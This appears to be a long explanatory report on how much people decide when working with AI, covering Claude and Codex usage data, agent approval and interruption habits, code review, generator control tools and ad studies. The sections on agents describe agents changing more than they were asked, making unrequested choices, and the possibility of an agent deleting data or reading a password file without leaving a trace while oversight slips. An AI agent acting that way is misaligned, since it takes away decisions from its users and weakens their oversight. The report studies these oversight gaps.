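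AI worked from minimal input in about a fifth of chats, and in about a third people set a task and hardly intervened afterwards. These figures give only a rough answer because neither is the share of decisions people made. For example, Anthropic notes that translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

Anthropic rates autonomy, the amount of decision-making that users leave to Claude, separately from automation, and the two don't always move together. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it found slightly more augmentation in chat, meaning that people collaborated with Claude more often, but they also left slightly more of the decisions to it.

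### Autonomy by type of output

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic broke these ratings down by what Claude produced, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude had the least autonomy when it produced calculations, translations and short answers. It had the most when it produced websites, apps, games and presentations, because a short description of any of these leaves hundreds of choices open. The result for presentations agrees with the Stanford figure for slide decks, though the two teams asked different questions.

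Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work. Better models don't seem to be the main reason for the gap, since it was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range Anthropic model.

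The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. For similar requests in Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt.

A writer who goes through thirteen rounds with Claude has about a dozen chances to redirect the text, but the number of rounds doesn't show how much the writer decided. They could use all of those chances to fix commas and leave the angle and the argument to Claude, or they could settle both in one long prompt. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are also probably unusual. Still, a person who sends only one prompt can't respond to the draft until Claude has finished it.

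People weren't always less involved when Claude wrote more. In work typical of higher-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in work typical of lower-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### Who delegates, and who wants to

Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use handed over whole tasks more often, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive commands and iterated more, although Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. This could be a learned skill, but Anthropic notes that early users who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

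For the June report, Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and even autonomy at work. They were about as likely as other users to report learning more with AI. These are self-reports, and Anthropic accepts that users' skills could be eroding without their noticing. The sample is also skewed, since about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations.

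When Anthropic asked what an economy shaped by AI should look like in ten years, over half of respondents hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people evidently want both, perhaps because they have different tasks in mind.

In a 2025 survey by Shao, Zope and colleagues, American workers favoured automation for about 46% of 844 tasks, mostly repetitive ones. Equal partnership with AI was the most commonly preferred level on the Human Agency Scale in 47 of 104 occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI specialists thought necessary.

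Equal partnership is much rarer in the Claude conversations, at under 10%. The comparison is loose because the workers rated tasks and the classifier rated conversations. Workers in arts, design and media were among the most reluctant to hand tasks over, and favoured automation for only about 17% of their tasks.

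## How much do people decide when AI agents carry out whole tasks?

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after every reply, an agent can keep working. Suppose the baker gets the loan and asks a programming agent to add online ordering to the bakery's website. The agent reads the site's files, picks a payment service, writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks and reports back. The baker decided that customers should be able to order online, but the agent decided nearly everything else, including some things the baker would have had opinions about, such as whether customers can cancel once the bread is in the oven.

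### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output.

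Claude took more actions per prompt when it did most of the planning, but also when the user was an expert. It typically took about 5 actions and wrote about 600 words in response to a novice's prompt, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. A model rated each user's expertise at the task in hand by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

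So a long run of actions is a poor sign that the user has lost control. The accountant whose exact rules guide twelve actions probably has more effective control than a novice whose vague request leads to five. Experts' sessions also went better. About 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

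Expertise probably explains only part of the difference in actions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% more from the bottom of the scale to the top, whereas the unadjusted number of actions more than doubles. The expertise ratings also come from the same transcripts as the success labels, so users may look more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

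All these figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so they probably overstate the human share of decisions. Anthropic also left out people who run Claude Code inside other companies' code editors. This could make the averages understate the human share, since those people have the code in front of them and may make more of the execution decisions.

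### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code originally asked users for permission before each action. Users could turn this off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that they did so more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

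Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt.

But the same argument makes the interruption rates hard to compare. Users also step in when they refuse a request, and the 5% figure doesn't include refusals. If a new user sees ten requests per turn and refuses one in 50, that user steps in about once every five turns. Experienced users interrupt about once every eleven turns, so they may step in less often overall, even though they interrupt more.

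Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people stopped Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

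Surveys give some support to both readings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to intervene mostly to protect their planning decisions.

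Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy used no more safeguards, and were more likely to approve an agent's requests for permission without looking closely. This held for 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action in the survey. If experienced users had replaced approval with monitoring, one would expect the developers who granted more autonomy to have added protection elsewhere.

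Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

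These are self-reports from people recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise suspect. Still, earlier interviews also cast doubt on the monitoring interpretation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that the developers rarely watched agents at work, and that those who did mostly skimmed. One developer had found that when an agent went off track, the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

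The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to watch. They exercised much of their control before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing forbidden actions and drafting a plan with the agent. Data on approvals and interruptions include almost none of this control. If a developer bars an agent from deleting files, and the tool enforces the rule, that one decision applies to every later session.

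Experienced users seem to check fewer individual actions, and the evidence that they compensate by watching the agent work is weak. It is more plausible that they compensate partly by giving better instructions.

### When nobody is asked

The February study also covered nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in software that other businesses had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, which leave the agent more to decide.

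Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude did the labelling and sometimes reported that a person was involved when there was only text a person had written, such as a message the agent was moderating. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had nobody involved. However, a person may have checked the results later, outside the records.

Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and some of these may have been tests. Even a reversible action stays in place if nobody notices it.

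Agents sometimes stop to ask a person for input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval before acting.

Such questions give planning decisions back to the user, but only those the agent identifies as open. The agent might ask the baker which payment service to use but not ask about cancellations.

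The February figures also predate a change in Claude Code's default. In August, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default on most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then tries another approach. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on several plans. According to Anthropic, the check caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did.

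That may well make users safer, because many approve actions without looking. But a check for danger doesn't show whether the agent is doing what the user wants. The change also makes auto-approval useless as a measure of trust, because users now get something close to it by default.

### Longer tasks and several agents at once

Users of OpenAI's agent Codex have quickly started to give it bigger pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

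Part of this rise could come from people sending more requests, which gives each person more chances to cross the threshold. The estimates also come from a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. But a twelvefold increase is large enough that people are almost certainly delegating longer tasks.

The length of a task doesn't show how many choices the user handed to the agent. A week of converting files to an exact specification may leave an agent less to decide than an hour of designing a home page. The order of requests is slightly more informative. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, so users tend to hand over the largest piece first and refine it afterwards. By the time they respond, the agent has made most of the choices in that piece.

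Running several agents at once divides a person's attention further. In the week before June 11, 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI ran only one agent at a time. Only 10.7% of OpenAI staff did, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median employee ran agents for 2.5 hours a day, but employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day. Someone supervising those agents for eight hours straight could give each agent-hour less than seven minutes.

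Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI as a preview of what other workplaces may look like when there are few barriers to adoption. But OpenAI is an unusual workplace because its staff build the product, can use it without limit and get plenty of training.

They also report that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. These numbers measure how much text the models produced, but not who controlled it. An agent that fails the same test twenty times generates more tokens than one that passes on the first try. A lawyer who dictates every clause of a contract and a lawyer who types "draft a contract" can end up with the same count. People almost certainly made fewer decisions per token, since nobody makes 50 times as many decisions as they did seven months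 earlier, but they may still have made all the decisions they cared about.

### Does review keep up?

Programmers have long had a second chance to exercise control, because a colleague usually reviews a proposed code change (a pull request) before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process among 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

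| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

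People reviewed more code in total, but more code also went without a colleague's review. For every 100 changes before the order, there were about 310 at the end. Colleagues reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Those changes weren't necessarily fully automated, because the developer who gave the agent the task may have read the result before it was added to the codebase.

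Reviewers apparently had less time for all changes, but they don't seem to have reviewed AI-made ones more lightly than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-made were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments after adjustment for size.

Even so, the share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier human review caught little, or the automated reviewers caught what people used to. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

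Reverts are an even weaker measure of human control. If the agent invents a cancellation policy for the bakery and the code runs without errors, nobody will revert the code, even though no person chose the policy.

The decline is less uniform in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, a rate that barely moved after early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

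Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. This group was already working with less review than others in early 2024.

Reviewers report that they are falling behind. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company that summer. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Among respondents, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

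Software that reviews code has not clearly relieved the pressure on reviewers. Most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found keeping up no easier than non-users did, and if anything slightly harder. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

Newman and colleagues also found that 71% of respondents had shifted their reviews towards design and intent. This matches the division of labour in Claude Code, where people keep most of the planning and hand over most of the execution. Reviewing intent works only if somebody knows what the intent was, and 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said less often. One reviewer said that authors, when asked about a choice, would answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that." If the reviewer then approves the change, the product includes a choice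 that the AI made and both people accepted.

When developers can't read everything, they take shortcuts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought it looked legitimate, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

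*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested what such checks catch. Participants worked with an agent on tasks that included silent defects, which are faults that don't show up in ordinary use. In one task, the agent got the refund logic wrong, and rerunning the task's example might not have exposed the error. Across 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, people did only a generic check 23 times, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to "check" its work. Some people brought up evidence of the fault but still failed to act on it correctly.

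Participants did better in a second round. They aimed their checks at likely faults and interpreted the results better, without checking more often. The baker could also check for a likely fault without reading any code, by placing an order and trying to cancel it at six in the morning.

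## How closely can a creator steer what AI generates?

Suppose the writer of the swimming-pool article asks an image generator to illustrate it with a caretaker locking the gates of a seaside pool at dusk. An enormous number of pictures would fit that request. The caretaker could be 25 or 60, and could fill the frame or stand at the far side of an empty car park. The generator produces one of these pictures, but the prompt doesn't determine which one.

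Many image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, moving towards a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise leads to a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a new one each time. Chatbots also use chance, picking each token at random from the likely ones. The prompt narrows the range of outputs, but the result also depends on the model's training and on chance.

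Invented round numbers can illustrate how much of an image's information the writer of the prompt supplies. A 50-word prompt carries perhaps 500 bits. Picking one image out of four adds at most 2 bits, so 600 rounds of picking add at most 1,200. A one-megabyte image file holds 8 million bits, so the writer has supplied about 0.02% of it.

Even 1,200 bits is a high estimate, because the picks add up to that only if every round builds on the image picked in the round before. If each round starts afresh and the writer keeps one favourite at the end, they have chosen one image out of 2,400, which amounts to about 11 bits.

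But these figures badly understate human influence, because most of the 8 million bits are detail nobody cares about, such as the exact ripples on the water. The bit that decides whether the pool is full or empty counts the same as a bit in a ripple. The information measure of Xie and colleagues has the same weakness. If the writer and readers care about only 2,000 yes-or-no questions about the picture, 1,700 bits could in principle settle most of them.

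But people also leave out details they care about. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish true indifference from several kinds of unstated wish. The writer may take for granted that the caretaker stands outside the gate, leave the lighting to the generator as one would to a trusted professional, or realize only on seeing a grinning caretaker that the caretaker shouldn't be smiling.

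Some systems try to draw out what users want by asking them questions. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes one that shows users visual questions, each chosen to reduce uncertainty about their intent as much as possible. In benchmark tests, its images matched the intended ones more closely than images from ordinary prompting did, and it took fewer steps to produce them.

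Wagner and colleagues also work out when words stop being an efficient way to ask. Let σ be the number of bits about the intended output that the result has to get right. Expressing them in words takes at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the extra cost of describing, say, the positions of shapes in a language that has to cover every subject. Making the thing directly, by drawing it or writing out the notes, takes H + R bits however fussy its maker is. H is the information in the output and R is the waste in the format. Words can therefore be shorter only while

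σ < H + R − Δ.

A prompt that could single out any possible 250-by-250-pixel picture would need about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

A long prompt may still take less effort than a sketch for a writer who can't draw, and Wagner and colleagues accept that formal methods take training. They recommend using words for the general idea and a sketch or mask for the layout.

### Tools that fix one thing at a time

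Most tools for finer control let the creator fix one aspect of the picture and leave the others to the generator.

| Tool | What the creator supplies | What it fixes | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | The number that produces the starting noise | The random draw, so the same model, prompt and settings give the same picture again | What that draw will look like |
| Reference image | A photo of the real pool | Roughly how a person, object or place looks | Where it goes and what happens there |
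| Pose or depth map | A stick figure, or a map of what is near and far | Posture or layout | Faces, clothes, materials, light |
| Repainting a region | A mask and a new prompt | Everything outside the mask | What appears inside it |
| Style fine-tuning | Example pictures for further training | A look that carries over to new pictures | Composition |
| Slider | A number, such as the strength of the prompt | How hard one influence pulls | How the picture changes as a result |
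| Layers | Separate edits to the figure, gate and background | Everything on the other layers | Whatever the creator hasn't edited |

Repainting and layers matter because they let a creator correct part of a picture without disturbing earlier choices, so those choices can accumulate. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) splits a finished picture into layers, so that a user can move a figure without changing the background. An editor that took written instructions struggled to move or resize things, and also shifted pixels that should have stayed put.

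*Artly* (2026) points out that most of these controls also work mainly by editing or varying pictures the generator has already made, so the creator reacts to a composition that nobody chose. Pose and depth maps are different because the creator supplies them before the picture is generated.

### How ControlNet makes a generator follow a drawing

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala designed ControlNet to make an existing image generator follow a drawn pose, outline or depth map (*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2023). They attached it to Stable Diffusion, which had learned by predicting the noise added to pictures. Collections of pictures with matching drawings are far smaller than the billions of images Stable Diffusion had learned from, so retraining the whole generator on them could have damaged what it had learned.

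ControlNet therefore leaves the original network locked and trains a copy of part of it. The network consists of blocks, each of which takes in a grid of numbers x and puts out another grid, F(x; Θ), where Θ stands for the block's learned parameters. The copy starts with the same parameters, but training can change them to Θ′. A small extra network turns the drawing into a grid of numbers c. The output of a block with ControlNet attached is

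y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′)).

The first term is what the original block would produce alone. The second is a correction from the copy, which receives the drawing as well as x. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple layers whose weights all start at zero, so at first the correction is zero and the generator works exactly as before. Training can still change the weights, because the size of each adjustment depends on the layer's input, which isn't zero.

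During training, the system gets a noisy picture with its caption and drawing, and has to predict the noise. The drawing makes this easier because it shows, for example, which blurry shape is an arm. Zhang and colleagues blank out half of the captions so that the system has to rely on the drawing. The system learns to follow the drawing abruptly. In one run, the output did not match the drawing for thousands of training steps, then began to match it at about step 6,100.

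When the user supplies a stick figure reaching for a lock, ControlNet's corrections push the picture towards a person in that pose at each step of removing noise. To use a depth map as well, the software adds the corrections from a second ControlNet. A separate slider, which Stable Diffusion already had, sets how strongly the generator follows the prompt. The software takes the difference between the noise predicted with and without the prompt and multiplies it by the number the user picks on the slider.

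ControlNet didn't follow layouts perfectly. Zhang and colleagues gave it maps marking which areas should be sky, wall and so on, then used software to find those areas in the generated images. The overlap was 0.35, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the same software on real photographs. Those results are now dated, but generated images still only approximately match a pose that the creator has specified exactly.

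### Text, music and video

Writers have an advantage over people who make pictures, because they can type over anything they dislike. An outline sets the order of the points, and a constraint such as "300 words, no statistics" sets a requirement the writer can check, but only a line edit determines the exact words. Participants in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) mentioned using AI at several of these levels, from getting feedback on outlines to finding a better word or rewriting a sentence that sounded weird.

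It is hard to describe in words how music should change over time. *MusGU+* (2026) cites research in which musicians struggled to express structure, arrangement and expressive detail in prompts. Separate tracks give producers more control, since they can replace the bass and keep the drums. *Stemphonic* (2026) generates synchronised tracks in one pass and lets the user set when each one plays. But the user can only name the type of each track, such as drums, and can't yet describe how it should sound.

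Video tools differ in how much planning they require from the user. According to *PersonaShot* (2026), some need a prompt for every shot, while others write the whole storyboard from a single sentence. With the second kind, the tool plans the sequence of shots instead of the user. Some systems generate the opening frame of each shot and then animate it, but *Mise-en-Video* (2026) argues that this guarantees consistency only between the opening frames. For example, a character may start two shots in the same coat but not finish them in it.

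### How well generators follow detailed instructions

Image generators have largely mastered the tests of a few years ago. On GenEval, which checks simple things such as objects, colours and small counts, scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) therefore uses 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points at the setting sun.

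| System | Pictures that met every hard requirement |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompt | 33.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 5.2% |

Hu and colleagues chose these prompts for their difficulty, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary requests fail. But the results show that a good-looking picture can still fail to match a precise instruction. GPT-6 Astra followed instructions best, but an AI judge rated its pictures less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

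Rewriting the prompt helped most when the picture depended on a calculation, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol could work out the dice in advance and describe them explicitly. But on spatial tasks, the share of fully correct pictures fell from 18.4% to 12.5% with rewriting. Rewriting can also reduce the user's control, since a rewriter that adds detail may make choices the user didn't know there were to make.

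A longer prompt doesn't reliably give a creator more control. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) found that a prompt's difficulty depends mainly on how many rules it ties to particular objects, and less on its length. A paragraph about the mood of a pool is probably easier for a model to follow than a short request for a red towel on the left bench and two blue ones on the right. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana Pro did best with marks drawn directly on an image. GPT-Image-1.5 did better when the same instructions were given in words, and best with a moderately detailed version rather than the most detailed one.

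Creators can steer video less closely. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 generators with scripts that set each shot's timing, camera and content, and the transition to the next shot. Only 28.5% of the requested dissolves came out as dissolves, while 45.9% became hard cuts. The generators scored 76 out of 100 for eye-level shots and 74 for a static camera, but 27 for tracking shots and 14 for tilted angles. When they missed the requested camera setting, they mostly produced a static camera, a wider framing or an eye-level view.

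The average scores therefore overstate how much control a creator has. A film-maker who asks for a static, eye-level shot will usually get one, but might well have got one without asking. Unusual instructions, which would change the outcome, fail most often.

Newer models don't improve in every respect. Kling 3.0 produced the right number of shots 67 percentage points more often than Kling 2.6, but the share of gradual transitions made as requested fell from 17.5% to 3.6%.

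### How creators divide the work

Film-makers who use AI cope with this by generating a lot of footage and throwing most of it away. *Map2Video* (Jo, Sakashita and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 34 of them, 29 of whom used more than one AI tool. Most said they made films entirely from AI footage, then refined them in ordinary editing software. Half complained about the difficulty of keeping characters and places consistent, and roughly a third complained about prompts that the generator didn't follow or characters in the wrong place.

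Jo and colleagues then built a tool in which film-makers draw a character's path on a map and preview the camera's view before generating anything. Twelve film-makers compared it with an ordinary tool that animates a starting image. They felt more in control with the drawn paths and copied a given scene 1.2 times faster. But one said the ordinary tool's unpredictability "made me try more variations", so creators may sometimes want less control.

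Musicians seem to keep control by using AI for only parts of a piece. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found few works that left the composing to AI. Musicians mostly used it for melody or drum pattern ideas, sound design or lyrics. A few gave up control on purpose, as in *The Laziness Complex*, a 2024 release whose makers describe it as lazy in artwork, sound and production.

In two surveys, freelance writers reported using AI far more than visual artists did. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), 73% of respondents used chatbots, most of them almost always. Three-quarters improved the results by revising their prompts and naming the audience. But 85% of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) never used generative AI in their work.

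Recruitment probably explains part of this gap. The writers took the survey as a paid task on Toloka, an online work platform, while most of the artists came through the social networks of a researcher who is also an illustrator. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have attracted people with strong negative views. By contrast, *I am not thinking anymore, just following the path* (2025) studied 16 digital comic authors and found that most handed over a considerable part of their creative work.

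Artists who refuse to use AI can still lose some creative choices to it. In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, some artists said clients had sent them AI-generated images, and one had to "springboard off" them. An illustrator in that position may paint the whole picture but use a composition that AI generated.

*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports that writers delegate more to AI when they are short of time, the text is routine, or they doubt their own language skills. Similarly, people used Claude's output verbatim less often as the stakes rose.

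### Photographer or client?

Some people hold that selection and iteration are authorship, as they are in photography. A photographer at the pool decides where to stand and when to press the shutter, takes 36 frames and prints one, but doesn't make the sea, the gates or the caretaker. Measured in bits, the photographer's choices specify no more than a prompt does. Choosing one frame out of 36 supplies about 5 bits, and choosing where to stand in a ten-metre square, to the nearest centimetre, supplies about 20. So anyone who uses the bits example to argue that prompters aren't authors would have to say the same of most photographers.

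Others compare prompting to commissioning an artist. A client who wants a mural can write a long brief and insist on a greyer sea, but people will still call the painter the author, even if the client rejects 600 sketches.

Defenders of the photography comparison can reply that a generator, unlike a commissioned artist, isn't a person with ideas of their own. That is a good reason not to call the generator the author, but it doesn't make the prompter the author, because it's possible that nobody chose the look on the caretaker's face, just as nobody chooses the pattern of frost on a window.

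Copyright law has its own tests, but control seems to depend mainly on whether creators can foresee what their changes will do. A photographer who steps to the left knows roughly how the picture will change and can check the viewfinder before taking it. Someone who changes a word in a prompt may get a different caretaker, gate and sky. The film-makers who tried the map tool described it as closer to "directing" than "generating", and they valued seeing the path and framing before committing to them.

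By that standard, writing a one-line prompt is commissioning a picture, while building one from a drawn pose, a photo of the real pool and a dozen repainted regions is much closer to photography. The 600 rounds could be either, depending on whether each round kept what the writer had already decided.

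## Does creative work turn out better when a person stays involved?

Whether human involvement improves creative work depends on which choices the person keeps and on what counts as better. Judges can rate a piece without knowing who made it. Companies can measure the market response, such as clicks on an ad, and measure it again after telling the audience that AI made the ad. The ad with the most clicks may not be the best-looking one, and it may lose its lead once viewers know that AI made it.

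### Starting from an AI draft

To advertise the bakery's new online ordering, the baker could ask a chatbot for an ad and touch it up, or write the ad and ask the chatbot what is wrong with it. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large language model in creative work*, call the chatbot a ghostwriter in the first case and a sounding board in the second. They had experts and nonexperts write ads with and without a language model, and measured how often people on social media clicked on the ads.

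The sounding board helped nonexperts, whose ads became closer in meaning to those of experts. The ghostwriter had no significant benefit and made experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, in which people who start from a draft stay too close to it. For example, an expert who might have opened with the smell of bread at six in the morning instead edits the draft's line, "Fresh bread, just a click away".

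In both assisted workflows, the person could change every word. The experts who used a ghostwriter therefore had full formal control, but the first draft seems to have reduced their effective control.

The experiment used models from the first two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A 2026 model would write a much better first draft, so staying close to it would do less harm and might even help. People probably still anchor on drafts, but using a model as a ghostwriter may no longer make an expert's ad worse.

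### When AI makes the whole ad

*The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared ads by human experts with expert ads that an image generator had modified and with ads that the generator had created from scratch. The AI-created ads outperformed the experts' ads, but the AI-modified ones did not.

The team later repeated the comparison on Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites. The AI-created ads had a 19% higher click-through rate (clicks per view), according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Modifying the experts' ads again produced no significant gain. In the lab, modified ads made people less likely to say they would buy the product, as HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising* reports. The researchers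 attribute this to the difficulty of keeping a scene realistic when the generator is constrained by an existing picture.

In one set of shampoo ads, some of the AI-created versions changed the design of the product, which a real advertiser may not be able to do. Lee and colleagues had already found that AI could improve packaging, so part of the gain may come from showing a nicer bottle than the one on sale.

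Together with Chen and Chan's result, this suggests that collaboration between people and AI suffers when one has to work within the other's finished draft. Experts did badly when they edited AI text, as did AI when it edited experts' pictures. But the two experiments used different media and old models, and editing tools have improved since.

A much larger comparison, *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), covers more than 16 billion ad views and 116 million clicks on an online ad platform. It looked at 4,633 "sibling" ads, AI-generated and human-made images that the same advertisers ran under identical campaign conditions. The AI-generated images got more clicks, but only when they didn't look like AI. About 59% of them passed as possibly human-made, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich. Vivid colours made people suspect AI, while prominent faces made them think of a human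 designer.

About 0.7% of the views in that dataset led to a click. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports 105,999 views for the Google field study, which would have produced about 770 clicks at the same rate. If the three kinds of ad had equal shares of the views, the 19% lead would amount to fewer than 50 clicks, and chance could easily produce a gap half that size. The sibling comparison is much harder to explain by chance, but its weakness is that advertisers chose when to use AI and may have done so when their existing image was weak.

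These results don't show that people can stop checking ads, because advertisers on the platform presumably discarded the bad AI images. If so, the clicks reflect human selection as well as AI generation.

The human role is clearer in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, which Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used to test their own system. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes how marketers generated background images with AI, checked them against brand standards and tested them on the public. The system used active learning, in which software chooses each test based on what it expects to learn. The resulting ads beat human designs. Because people vetted the images, this was an assisted workflow, even though AI generated them and software took over much of the choice between versions.

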